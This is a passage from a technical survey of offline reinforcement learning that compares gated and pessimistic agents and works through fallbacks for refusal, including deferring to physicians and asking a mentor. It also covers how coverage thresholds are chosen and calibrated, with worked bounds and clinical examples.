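Splitting the episodes into H groups, one for each step, removes the dependence. V̂_{h+1} is then a fixed function as far as the regression at step h is concerned, and the ordinary self-normalised bound applies however jagged the function is. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues credit earlier papers with using data splitting to avoid the grid argument for penalised agents. With the usual scaling of a linear MDP, the weight vector for step h has length at most H√d. A target between 0 and H has sub-Gaussian noise with R = H/2, so a sufficient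 choice is

β = H√(λd) + (H/2)·√(2 log(H/δ) + d log(1 + K/(λH))).

If the physicians in the log changed their prescribing in response to earlier outcomes, the learner should use the earliest group of episodes for the last step and the latest group for the first. V̂_{h+1} then depends only on episodes that ended before the group for step h began, so the noise in that group still has mean zero. With the opposite order, outcomes in the group for step h could have influenced the prescribing in the episodes used to compute V̂_{h+1}.

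For a gated agent, the higher scores that come with splitting also mean that fewer actions pass a given threshold.

### A penalty meets the same bound

A penalised agent such as PEVI has no gate, but it satisfies the same bound. For a valid β, its estimate V̂_1 never exceeds the true value of its policy, so it is enough to bound V^π − V̂_1. Following π for one step adds at most 2β·u_h to this difference. The earlier proof added up these terms until the end of the episode. The sum can instead stop when π first takes a pair with a score above τ, say at step t. From there on, π earns at most H − t + 1, and V̂_t is at least 0 because of clipping. Hence

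V^π − V^π̂ ≤ 2β·E_π[Σ_{h<t} u_h] + H·p(τ) ≤ 2Hβτ + H·p(τ).

If π never leaves the known set, the sum runs over all H steps.

The penalised agent doesn't use the threshold τ, which appears only in the proof. The bound therefore holds for every τ at once, and the analyst can pick the best one afterwards, separately for each comparison policy. A gated agent has the guarantee only for the threshold its designer chose in advance. The middle expression is also smaller than the gate's bound whenever the scores along the covered path are below the threshold.

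For a numerical comparison, let H = 10, β = 20 and τ = 0.0025. Suppose the comparison policy has a score of 0.002 on every covered step and an exit probability of 5%.

| | Error on covered steps | Cost of leaving | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2 × 10 × 20 × 0.0025 = 1.0 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Penalty | 2 × 10 × 20 × 0.002 = 0.8 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 1.3 |

Both bounds are informative because they are below the largest possible return, 10, but they require a very large log. A score of 0.002 corresponds to 250,000 direct observations at each step. Even then, β = 20 is optimistically low, because the formula gives about 34 with λ = 1, a single feature and a 5% chance of failure.

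The gate could match the penalty's bound of 1.3 with a threshold of exactly 0.002. At 0.0019, it would block every step of the comparison policy's path, and its bound would rise to the trivial value of 10.

Stopping the sum at the first exit also improves on PEVI's original bound. Suppose that in 5% of episodes the comparison policy's whole path lies in directions without data, where every score is 1. The original bound adds 2β = 40 for each such step and comes to about 21, more than twice the largest possible return, while the stopped version remains at about 1.3. Yin and Wang criticise the original bound for this reason, noting that its constant part can grow as H² when the log contains no data for some state-action pairs.

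The penalty's advantage grows when the comparison policy is the logged policy itself. Assume that the episodes are independent and that each regression uses n of them. By the leverage-score argument, a new vector from the logged policy fails the gate with probability at most about d/(τ²n). Over H steps the exit probability is at most H times that, so the gate's bound becomes

2Hβτ + H²d/(τ²n).

Even with the best τ, the gate's bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3). The penalised agent's bound depends on the average score, which is at most √(2d/n) for λ = 1, so it shrinks as 1/√n. With d = 10, a million episodes per regression, and H and β as before, the gate's bound is about 10.3 and the penalised agent's is about 1.8. The gate's bound therefore does not rule out even the largest possible loss relative to the logged policy.

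A designer can combine the gate and the penalty by subtracting the penalty inside the known set and refusing outside it. The same proof then gives the middle expression of the penalised agent's bound, evaluated at the chosen threshold. In the first example, the combined agent has the same bound as the penalised agent, 1.3, and can still refuse.

### An error limit for each action, and a visible refusal

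A gate adds a guarantee about individual actions. Whenever the gated agent acts, the estimate behind that action is within βτ (0.05 in the first example) of its expected target. These errors add up over the remaining steps, so the agent's prediction of its own future return is off by at most Hβτ, or 0.5, in either direction. A physician who reviews a recommendation can therefore apply the same error limit to every prediction she sees, provided the linear model is correct and β is large enough.

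A penalised agent provides only a lower bound on the true value, and a large penalty can push that bound down to 0 even where the true value is close to 10.

Staying near the data is not unique to agents with a gate. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms, including MOReL, learn policies with only a small chance of leaving the logged state-action pairs, provided the log covers the best policy. This holds even if the logged rewards are wrong. In a small grid world, PEVI learned to reach a key and avoid lava even when the researchers negated the true rewards or replaced them with zeros or random numbers. Logged episodes that touched the lava had ended early, and PEVI gave short episodes a low value.

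A penalised agent still acts in a state where no action is familiar, and its output does not distinguish that choice from a well-founded one. When a gated agent refuses to act, an operator can see the refusal, count it and respond to it.

The bound does not limit how often this happens, because p(τ) is the comparison policy's exit probability, not the learned policy's refusal rate. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 at each of the first six steps and then reaches a state where every action fails the gate, while another gives 0.5 at each of ten familiar steps. The gated agent takes the first route, because its total reward is 6 rather than 5, and refuses at step 7 of every episode. If refusing carried a penalty of 1 for each of the four remaining steps, as it would with a HALT state with κ = 1 and no discounting, the first route's total would fall to 2 and the agent would take the second.

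## What should happen when the agent refuses?

The bound for a gated agent is based on the assumption that a refusal ends the episode and the agent earns nothing afterwards. Instead of stopping, the agent could follow the logged policy, for instance by leaving the decision to the clinicians whose past decisions make up the log, or ask a human for help. The guarantee depends on the choice of fallback, because the loss from a refusal is the difference between what the comparison policy would have earned from that point on and what the fallback earns.

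### How the fallback enters the bound

If the agent refuses at step h in state s, a fallback takes over for the rest of the episode, with expected return F_h(s) from that point. The planning procedure needs two changes. If no action passes the gate, the agent sets V̂_h(s) to F_h(s) instead of 0. If some actions pass, the agent still hands over to the fallback whenever F_h(s) exceeds all their estimated values.

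The earlier proof then works with a policy that copies the comparison policy π and hands over, instead of stopping, when π would leave the known set. If t is the step at which π first leaves, the result is

V^π − V^π̂ ≤ 2Hβτ + E[V_t^π(s_t) − F_t(s_t)],

where episodes in which π never leaves count as 0 in the average. Like the bound it extends, this is a derivation and not a published theorem. If the agent knows F only to within ε, the right side grows by 2ε.

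Suppose that H = 10, β = 20, τ = 0.0025 and the exit probability is 5%, as before, and that π would have earned 6 on average after leaving.

| Fallback | Return after a refusal | Cost of leaving | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 0 | 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Logged policy | 5 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Human, minus the cost of asking | 7 | 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05 | 0.95 |

The last term is zero if the logged policy is both the fallback and the comparison policy. With stopping as the fallback, the gate's bound relative to the logged policy was too loose to be useful. Without the exit term, the designer can make the bound as small as she likes by lowering τ. If τ is low enough, the agent always hands over to the logged policy, so it performs exactly like that policy and never improves on it.

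### Stopping, and a vehicle in traffic

Stopping is the easiest fallback to analyse if its value is known in advance. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that receives one input after another and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 and can give an arbitrarily large negative reward. Following the policy is worthwhile at one reference input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so an input's distance from the reference measures how unfamiliar it is.

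Caution is provably necessary. If the average distance is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Caution is also provably not always enough. If all T inputs lie at distance T, no agent can safely find out whether acting is beneficial, and every agent's shortfall against the best choices grows in proportion to T.

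Their algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln T. Closer in, it divides the space into small cubes and acts in each one until it learns from the rewards there that acting is harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. An offline agent could not run the inner part, which learns by acting, but it could use the outer rule, which decides when to abstain from distance alone.

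The analysis assumes that acting can never beat stopping by more than 1, which is false for a vehicle in traffic. Suppose a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway runs into thick smoke. Its log contains no thick smoke, so every action fails the gate. The car crashes 10% of the time if it stops in its lane, and 1% of the time if it slows down but keeps driving in the lane, as drivers in the log did in fog. If a crash is a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 100 for stopping and 10 for following the logged policy. Asking a human to take over is not enough by itself, because the car needs another fallback until she does. If she needs eight seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 220 metres in that time.

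Stopping is also an action with its own feature vector, and its uncertainty score may be as high as those of the actions the gate just refused. For example, driving logs rarely show a car stopping in the middle lane of a motorway. The designer can treat stopping as safe only if she has evidence for this from outside the log, as she might for a warehouse robot that can stand still. MOReL's HALT state steers the agent away from such situations during planning, but it doesn't make stopping safer once the agent is in one.

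### Copying the logged policy where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement means learning a policy that is, with high probability, no worse than the one already in use. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) introduce SPIBB, which falls back on the logged policy for individual actions. If a state-action pair appears in the log fewer than N∧ times, the learned policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the logged policy. The remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

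Suppose physicians gave patients in some state drug A 50% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 20%, and that only C has fewer than N∧ records. SPIBB keeps giving C to 20% of these patients and gives the other 80% whichever of A and B looks better. It therefore still uses the unfamiliar drug, which a gate would block. A variant of SPIBB can give C less often than the physicians did, but not more often. The variant has no safety theorem, though it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

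For the original, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy's return is at most ζ below that of the logged policy, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) · log(2SA·2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible return, and the estimated gain is how much better the learned policy does than the logged one in a model fitted to the log.

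One of the test problems is a grid of 25 cells with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With δ = 5%, N∧ would have to be about 33 million to bring the first term down to 0.1. The experiments used values such as 20, which makes the first term about 128, too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Laroche and colleagues repeated the training on 100,000 randomly generated logs and averaged the results of the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the log beat the logged policy on average, but its worst policies performed very badly, sometimes even with large logs. As in the five-action bandit, the learner relied on value estimates for actions that appeared only once or twice. The SPIBB variant outperformed the logged policy even in its worst runs.

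In randomly generated problems with a nearly optimal logged policy, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe. With a poor logged policy, ordinary learning was safe too, and it improved faster on small logs because SPIBB kept copying bad decisions.

### Changing only a few decisions

SPIBB needs the logged policy's action probabilities, which a hospital can't write down for its physicians. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves safety bounds for the case where the learner estimates them from the log. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reports that SPIBB's worst results in a grid world deteriorated when estimates replaced the true probabilities. The method it proposes, Decision Points RL, doesn't need these probabilities.

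V^b(s) is the logged policy's expected return from state s, and Q^b(s,a) is its action value for a in s. Decision Points RL allows an action only if the pair (s,a) appears at least N∧ times and the estimate of Q^b(s,a) is at least the estimate of V^b(s). A state with at least one such action is a decision point. In every other state the agent outputs "defer", and the physician acts as before.

The guarantee follows from a standard identity:

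V^π − V^b = E_π[Σ_t γ^t (Q^b(s_t,a_t) − V^b(s_t))].

The gain over the logged policy is a sum of advantages, one for each step, and a step on which the agent defers contributes exactly zero. The learner therefore needs accurate estimates only for the pairs it might change. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the logged policy is at most

(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((1/N∧) · log(C/δ)),

where C is the number of pairs that appear at least N∧ times. In the 25-cell grid, a bound of 0.1 requires N∧ to be about 300,000 if all 100 pairs qualify. That is about a hundredth of SPIBB's figure when SPIBB's estimated gain is zero, but still far more than most logs contain.

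Deferring to the logged policy also helps the agent plan. Sharma and colleagues describe a problem in which one action leads to many different states, nearly all with good outcomes, but each too rare in the log for reliable estimates. A pessimistic agent avoids the action, and so does a gated agent that stops in such states and earns nothing. Decision Points RL estimates the action's value from the returns that followed it in the log. The log contains enough of these returns for a reliable estimate, even though the trajectories passed through different states.

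For continuous measurements, the method counts logged states within a set distance of the patient's state and looks only one decision ahead. Sharma and colleagues applied this version to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method they tested whose estimated value exceeded that of the physicians' own decisions. As in the OVISS study of septic shock, this improvement is only an estimate from past records. The method proposes so few changes that a physician can review them one by one.

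### What "no worse than the logged policy" requires

Both theorems bound the loss only with a certain probability, so "no worse" means "probably not much worse". They also assume that the fallback behaves after deployment as the logged policy did. If the experienced physicians have left, or if they decide differently because an agent now handles the routine cases, handing over no longer earns V^b.

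The state must also contain whatever influenced both the logged decisions and the outcomes. Suppose physicians gave a drug only to patients who looked strong, and the records don't mention how patients looked. The drug's estimated advantage will then be too high, no matter how many records there are. Deferring to the physician is still safe, because the physician can look at the patient, but the agent may do harm when it changes the physician's decision.

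Which policy collected the data matters less. SPIBB's theory assumes that the data came from the policy being improved. When Laroche and colleagues used data from random actions instead, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, though it was not completely safe when there were 20 or fewer episodes and N∧ was 10 or less.

Finally, a hospital whose physicians systematically undertreat a group of patients would keep undertreating them wherever the agent defers.

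### A small reward for abstaining

SPIBB and Decision Points RL use counts to decide where to change the logged policy. Sawarni and colleagues use the logged outcomes instead, in a setting with a single decision between two treatments. Each record in their log contains a patient's measurements, the treatment given and an outcome between 0 and 1. The learner chooses from a fixed class of policies, such as small decision trees, and may abstain for some patients.

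A learner that abstains earns the average of the two expected outcomes plus a small bonus p, so abstaining is worth p more than choosing between them by coin toss. Suppose the expected outcome is 0.70 with a drug and 0.66 without it. With p = 0.05, abstaining earns 0.73, which is more than either option. If the expected outcomes are 0.90 and 0.46, abstaining still earns 0.73, but giving the drug earns 0.90. Abstaining is the best choice whenever the two expected outcomes differ by less than 2p.

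The learner does not know the expected outcomes, so it works in two stages, each with half of the log:

1. It estimates the value of every policy in the class, weighting each outcome by the inverse of the probability that such a patient received that treatment. It keeps the policy with the highest estimate, π̂, and every other policy whose estimate is so close that it might be the best.
2. It turns each of these near-optimal policies into one that follows π̂ where the two agree and abstains where they disagree. Using the other half of the log, it picks the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, bonus included.

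The shortfall against the best policy in the class that never abstains is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

A/(pκ²n), with A = v·log(n/v) + log(1/δ).

Here n is the number of patients, v is the VC dimension (a standard measure of how rich a class of policies is), and every patient receives each treatment with probability at least κ. A learner that must always decide has a bound of order √(A/n)/κ in general. Quadrupling the number of patients roughly halves that bound, but divides the abstaining learner's bound by almost four.

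The abstaining learner's faster rate gives it a smaller bound only with enough data. Suppose a trial assigned the treatments by coin toss, with v = 5, p = 0.05, δ = 5% and all unspecified constants set to 1. For 10,000 patients, the bound is 0.33 for the abstaining learner and 0.13 for the other. For a million patients, the bounds are 0.005 and 0.016, respectively.

Learning is slow mainly because of patients for whom the two treatments are almost equally good, and the bonus means the learner doesn't have to decide which is better for them. But only the abstaining learner receives the bonus, so the fast rate leads to better outcomes only if the physician who takes over does better than a coin toss by p. If she does no better, the slower bound still holds.

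Sawarni and colleagues also derive the bonus by assuming that outcomes may have shifted by up to α since the log was collected. Committing to a treatment can then lose up to α, while tossing a coin can lose only α/2, so maximising the worst-case value is the same as using a bonus of α/2.

One method for safe improvement replaces every abstention with the decision of the policy already in use. It trains one candidate policy for each of several bonuses, since a higher bonus usually means more abstentions and fewer changes. It then tests the candidates on held-out data, correcting for the number of tests, and adopts the first whose estimated gain is significantly above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more patients, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer,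 testing only the policy with the highest estimate worked better.

The method assumes that κ is above zero, so a coverage test is still needed. In the toy treatment records, no patient with impaired kidneys received the diuretic, so κ is zero and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also covers only single decisions. In a sequence of decisions, abstaining can change which states the agent reaches next, and the proof does not account for this.

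### Asking a human

An agent that asks for help can learn from the answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid an irreparable mistake. In each round, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving all T rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

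To use the mentor's answer on a new input, the agent must assume local generalisation. This means that on input x, taking the action the mentor chose for x′ instead of the one the mentor would choose for x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent's worst-case chance of catastrophe goes to one if the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. In their proof, they divide the inputs into many small sections and randomly choose which action is safe in each, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

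Suppose a line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time in those sections. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of survival is about 0.001%.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. It then mostly follows such a learner, but asks the mentor when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the learner now proposes. As the number of rounds T grows, both the agent's extra risk relative to the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero.

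*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to Markov decision processes in which some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that enters a trap early falls further behind at every later step. The agent's shortfall and the number of questions it asks both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms and other factors, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a state.

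The proof splits the shortfall into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the other from ending up in worse states than she would. The second part is at most T times the total extra risk in the catastrophe problem. That total shrinks as T grows, so the second part grows more slowly than T.

When n is large, the number of questions grows almost as fast as T. Ignoring the other factors, the agent would ask 100,000 questions in a million steps with two measurements, and about 530,000 with ten. It has to cover the state space with questions, just as the learner of Modi and colleagues had to fill it with small balls. The theorem also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two states are and knows which class of policies the mentor's belongs to.

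This agent starts without data, so the theorem does not yet cover an agent trained on logged data. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks, but they leave that to future work. Learning to Yield and Request Control, a benchmark problem from 2025, is closer to the offline setting because its agents train without contact with the expert and must decide in new environments when to hand over control.

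When the agent refuses, a mentor's answer is enough if the agent only has to match her performance. To outperform her, it also needs data on the actions she avoids, such as giving the diuretic to patients with impaired kidneys, and her answers don't provide that data.

### How people respond to an adviser that abstains

In many applications the agent only advises, and a human makes every decision. Its refusals may affect how she treats the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 455 participants. Each made eight personal finance decisions, first alone and then again after a message from an AI adviser. The adviser gave one group advice on every question, but told the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four. Both groups received advice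 on the last two questions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the drop among the other participants was not. The adviser abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so better advice cannot explain the result.

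Among the self-rated experts, abstaining seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice on questions they had first answered wrongly. Both groups accepted it at similar rates before the first abstention. Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41% in the group that always received advice, but was 67% in the group whose adviser sometimes abstained. Experts in the second group also reported about 20% less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues see this as the mechanism, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

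The self-rated experts were 115 people recruited online, so physicians might not respond the same way. A gate also abstains on unfamiliar cases rather than at random, which could make its abstentions more frustrating or more credible.

What the human sees when the agent refuses may also matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. An agent that refuses but still shows its best guess could therefore discourage the physician from admitting that she doesn't know either.

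## How should the threshold be chosen?

The threshold τ affects both terms of the gated agent's bound, 2Hβτ + H·p(τ). Raising τ admits actions with larger estimation errors, and lowering it makes more good policies leave the known set. The table shows both effects for H = 10, β = 20 and a made-up comparison policy.

| Threshold τ | Error term | Exit probability | Exit term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
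| 0.001 | 0.4 | 60% | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.0025 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 2.0 | 2% | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.025 | 10.0 | 0% | 0 | 10.0 |

Raising τ by 0.001 adds 0.4 to the error term, so it helps only if the exit probability falls by at least four percentage points. The designer can compute the error term in advance, but the exit probability depends on which states the comparison policy visits, and she may not be able to determine that from the log. In practice, she has to start from something she knows: the error she will accept, the loss from refusing, or the scores in the log.

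### A threshold from the error bound

The error term stays at or below 1 only if τ is at most 1/(2Hβ), which is 0.0025 here. A feature vector of length 1 reaches that score after about 1/τ² = 160,000 observations in its direction, and the log must contain that many at each of the ten steps. If the learner uses a separate group of episodes for each step, as the proof for a hard gate requires, the total is 1.6 million episodes.

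In general, each step requires 4H²β² observations. Since β grows in proportion to H, doubling the horizon multiplies this number by 16. Using the formula's value of about 34 for β instead of 20 raises the requirement to about 470,000.

Real logs are much smaller. For the diuretic study, with H = 8 and the same β, the threshold would be 0.0031. Even if all 36,570 hospital stays had the same feature vector of length 1, that vector's score would be 0.0052, which is above the threshold, so the gate would block it.

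The core-set planner of Yin and colleagues uses a threshold of 1, which looks 400 times looser because the planner enters each core pair into the data matrix only once, however many rollouts it runs from that pair. If we count each of m rollouts as a separate observation and scale λ to match, the data matrix becomes mΛ and every score shrinks by a factor of √m. With 160,000 rollouts per core pair, a score of 1 becomes 0.0025. An offline agent usually has one outcome for each logged pair and cannot collect more, so it cannot reduce its scores this way.

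Lowering the threshold would also do little to improve the planner. With d = 10 and λ = 0.01, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the factor that multiplies rollout noise in the predictions only from 13.0 to 12.1, because the limit on the core set's size grows from 168 pairs to about 14,700. The limit on simulator queries grows with the square of the size limit, so it rises more than 7,000-fold. Running more rollouts from a small core set reduces the error with far fewer simulator queries.

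### A threshold from the cost of refusing

Chow derived a cost-based rule for classifiers in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and refusing to give a label costs c. The most probable label has an expected cost of 1 minus its probability, so the classifier should refuse an input x if

max_z P(z | x) ≤ 1 − c,

where z runs over the possible labels. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two labels and c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if one label has a probability above 0.8. If a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as a referral, c is 0.1 and the classifier needs to be more than 90% sure. The cost can also vary with the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

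Chow's paper also shows how to compute the error rate from the refusal rate. Inputs exactly at the threshold have an error probability of c, so if c = 0.2, loosening the threshold just enough to accept another 1% of inputs adds about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) likewise describes the rule as inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data.

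*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. A language model writes its solution to a mathematics problem piece by piece. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Stopping early earns a fixed reward r⊥, which represents the worth of passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. The value at any point is the probability that the final answer will be correct, and the model stops as soon as this value drops below r⊥. If the values are exact, the rule does at least as well as both always finishing and always stopping at the start.

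The rule can still stop too early. Suppose r⊥ is 0.5 and the current value is 0.45, but the next line is equally likely to change the value to 0.9 or 0. Stopping now gives 0.5, whereas writing one more line and then deciding gives 0.7 on average. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal if the model already follows the best policy without abstention. This works for text, where the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. With patients, chance also affects what happens after each treatment, so the gamble in the example could arise even under the best treatment policy. An offline planner should therefore compare the fallback with a value that includes the option of handing over later. The planner that sets V̂ to the fallback's return when it refuses already does so.

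In experiments, Davidov and colleagues estimated the value with a small neural network that takes the language model's internal activations as input. Phi-3 correctly answered 16% of a set of competition problems. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts under this rule, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative method.

For these results, they set the cut-off at the quantile of the estimated values on held-out problems that would give a desired rate of abstention, rather than setting it directly from a cost. The actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. With a quantile, only the ranking of the estimates affects accuracy, so it does no harm if all of them are too high. A designer who sets r⊥ to the true worth of the fallback needs the estimates to be calibrated probabilities, and the paper's analysis found that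 their calibration could be improved.

Davidov and colleagues trained their estimator on completed solutions by the same model, each marked right or wrong, but an offline agent has no completed episodes of its new policy. Outside the known set, its value estimates depend on weights that the data do not determine. If the model fitted to the toy treatment records gave the diuretic a value of 6 for a patient with impaired kidneys, and the fallback had a value of 5, a cost rule would recommend the drug without any evidence. The agent therefore needs to apply the cost comparison only to actions that pass a coverage test.

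Costs can set the coverage threshold itself if β is valid and the agent's estimates of later returns are pessimistic. Acting is then at least as good as the fallback whenever the fitted value exceeds the fallback's return F by at least β·u, so the threshold for that action is

u(s,a) ≤ (φ(s,a)ᵀŵ − F)/β.

With β = 20, the score can be at most 0.05 for an apparent gain of 1, and at most 0.005 for a gain of 0.1. This rule is the pessimistic agent with "ask a physician" as an extra action, and it needs the same realistic β that made the error-based threshold so strict.

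Experience after deployment can show an agent that its threshold is too loose, but not that it is too strict. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies a classifier that can abstain. For each input it abstains on, it incurs a loss c and never sees the correct label. When it answers, it can use the label to calculate the loss for every possible threshold on that input. When it abstains, it can calculate the loss only for thresholds that would also have abstained. An agent that starts with a strict threshold therefore gets no evidence about the cases it refuses.

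### Quantiles of the logged data

The simplest data-based threshold is a quantile. When states are continuous, Liu and colleagues suggest setting b, the cut-off of their density gate, to a percentile of the estimated densities, so that the gate removes rare outliers. For a simulated hopping robot, they filtered out states below the 2nd percentile of a density-like score.

For discrete states, one suggestion is to set b = n₀/n, where n is the size of the log and n₀ is the number of observations the designer thinks are needed. In a plain table with λ = 1, requiring 10 observations corresponds to a threshold of about 0.30 on the uncertainty score.

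Liu and colleagues also recommend checking, after training, how often the gate accepts the learned policy's actions in the logged states, and lowering b and retraining if the share is very small. This check can detect a gate that blocks nearly everything, but it doesn't test how the gate behaves in states that only the new policy reaches. In a pole-balancing task, they report results for the best of three cut-offs, a comparison that a hospital could not run on its patients.

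Setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores limits the share of logged pairs that the gate rejects, but not the prediction error on the pairs it accepts. In the two-feature log, 4 of the 104 entries are copies of (0, 1), so the 98th percentile is 0.45, the score of that vector. If the log held a thousand times as many copies of each vector, the same percentile would be 0.016. Each gate would accept its entire log, but predictions at the threshold would be about 28 times less certain with the smaller log.

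Papers also differ on which quantile to use. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measures unfamiliarity by the distance to the ten nearest logged pairs and penalises every pair beyond the 0.3 quantile, a value chosen by preliminary tuning. Under that rule, 70% of the log counts as at least somewhat unfamiliar, compared with 2% under the percentile that Liu and colleagues used for the robot. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) sets the threshold at the mean of a familiarity score minus n standard deviations, where the designer chooses n.

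### Calibration on held-out episodes

Conformal calibration sets the threshold τ to a quantile of held-out uncertainty scores and bounds the probability that a new episode exceeds it. The designer builds the data matrix from one part of the log, holds out n other episodes and records the highest uncertainty score in each. She then sets τ to the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If a new episode comes from the same policy and the same kind of patients, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so it exceeds τ with probability at most α.

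With 99 held-out episodes and α = 10%, τ is the 90th smallest value. The logged policy then leaves the known set in at most 10% of episodes, averaged over possible held-out sets. For H = 10, its exit term is at most 1. Calibrating on whole episodes matters because a gate that accepts 98% of individual pairs could still reject at least one pair in up to 20% of ten-step episodes.

The guarantee concerns refusals, so the error term may still be large. Designers can also calibrate on prediction errors, as *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) does. A disagreement of 0.5 between several value networks may be high in one task and low in another, so *UNIQ* divides the disagreement by a quantile of the held-out prediction errors. In a single run on a simulated hopping task, removing this step lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. Upadhyay describes the quantile as a common scale factor, not a guarantee for each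 state, so a rescaled disagreement below 1 in a given state does not bound the error in that state.

A sequence of statistical tests can limit how many bad cases a threshold lets through. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses this approach, called Learn-then-Test, to select logged episodes for training. It tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order, each at level δ, and stops at the first one it cannot certify. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold selects a set in which at most a fraction α of the episodes are unsafe. The tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the procedure can certify a threshold that violates this limit only if it wrongly certifies the first such threshold in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

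For a gate, the designer could start with a low τ and raise it while the share of accepted cases with large errors stays provably below α. But a very low τ accepts too few cases for certification. With α and δ both at 5%, certification requires at least 59 accepted held-out cases, even if none has a large error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Partly for this reason, *Certified Safety Curation* starts at the 0.85 quantile of its safety score. If no threshold passes, it returns a selection marked as uncertified.

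### Why the calibration may not hold for the new policy

These guarantees require new cases to resemble the held-out ones, but the agent learns a new policy to act differently. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of such a change on a fixed model that predicts a robot arm's next camera view. They used 192 recorded transitions from a real arm to calibrate error limits meant to hold 90% of the time. They then changed how often each transition appeared so that the test data contained more large movements, which the model predicts less well.

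| Shift towards large movements | Coverage with ordinary calibration | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Neither the model nor the arm changed, yet under the strong shift the error limits failed almost half the time. Reweighting repaired this by giving each calibration case a weight equal to how much more common it is in the new data:

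w(s,a) = (d_new(s)/d_log(s)) · (π_new(a|s)/π_log(a|s)),

where d is how often a policy visits a state and π is the probability that it takes the action there.

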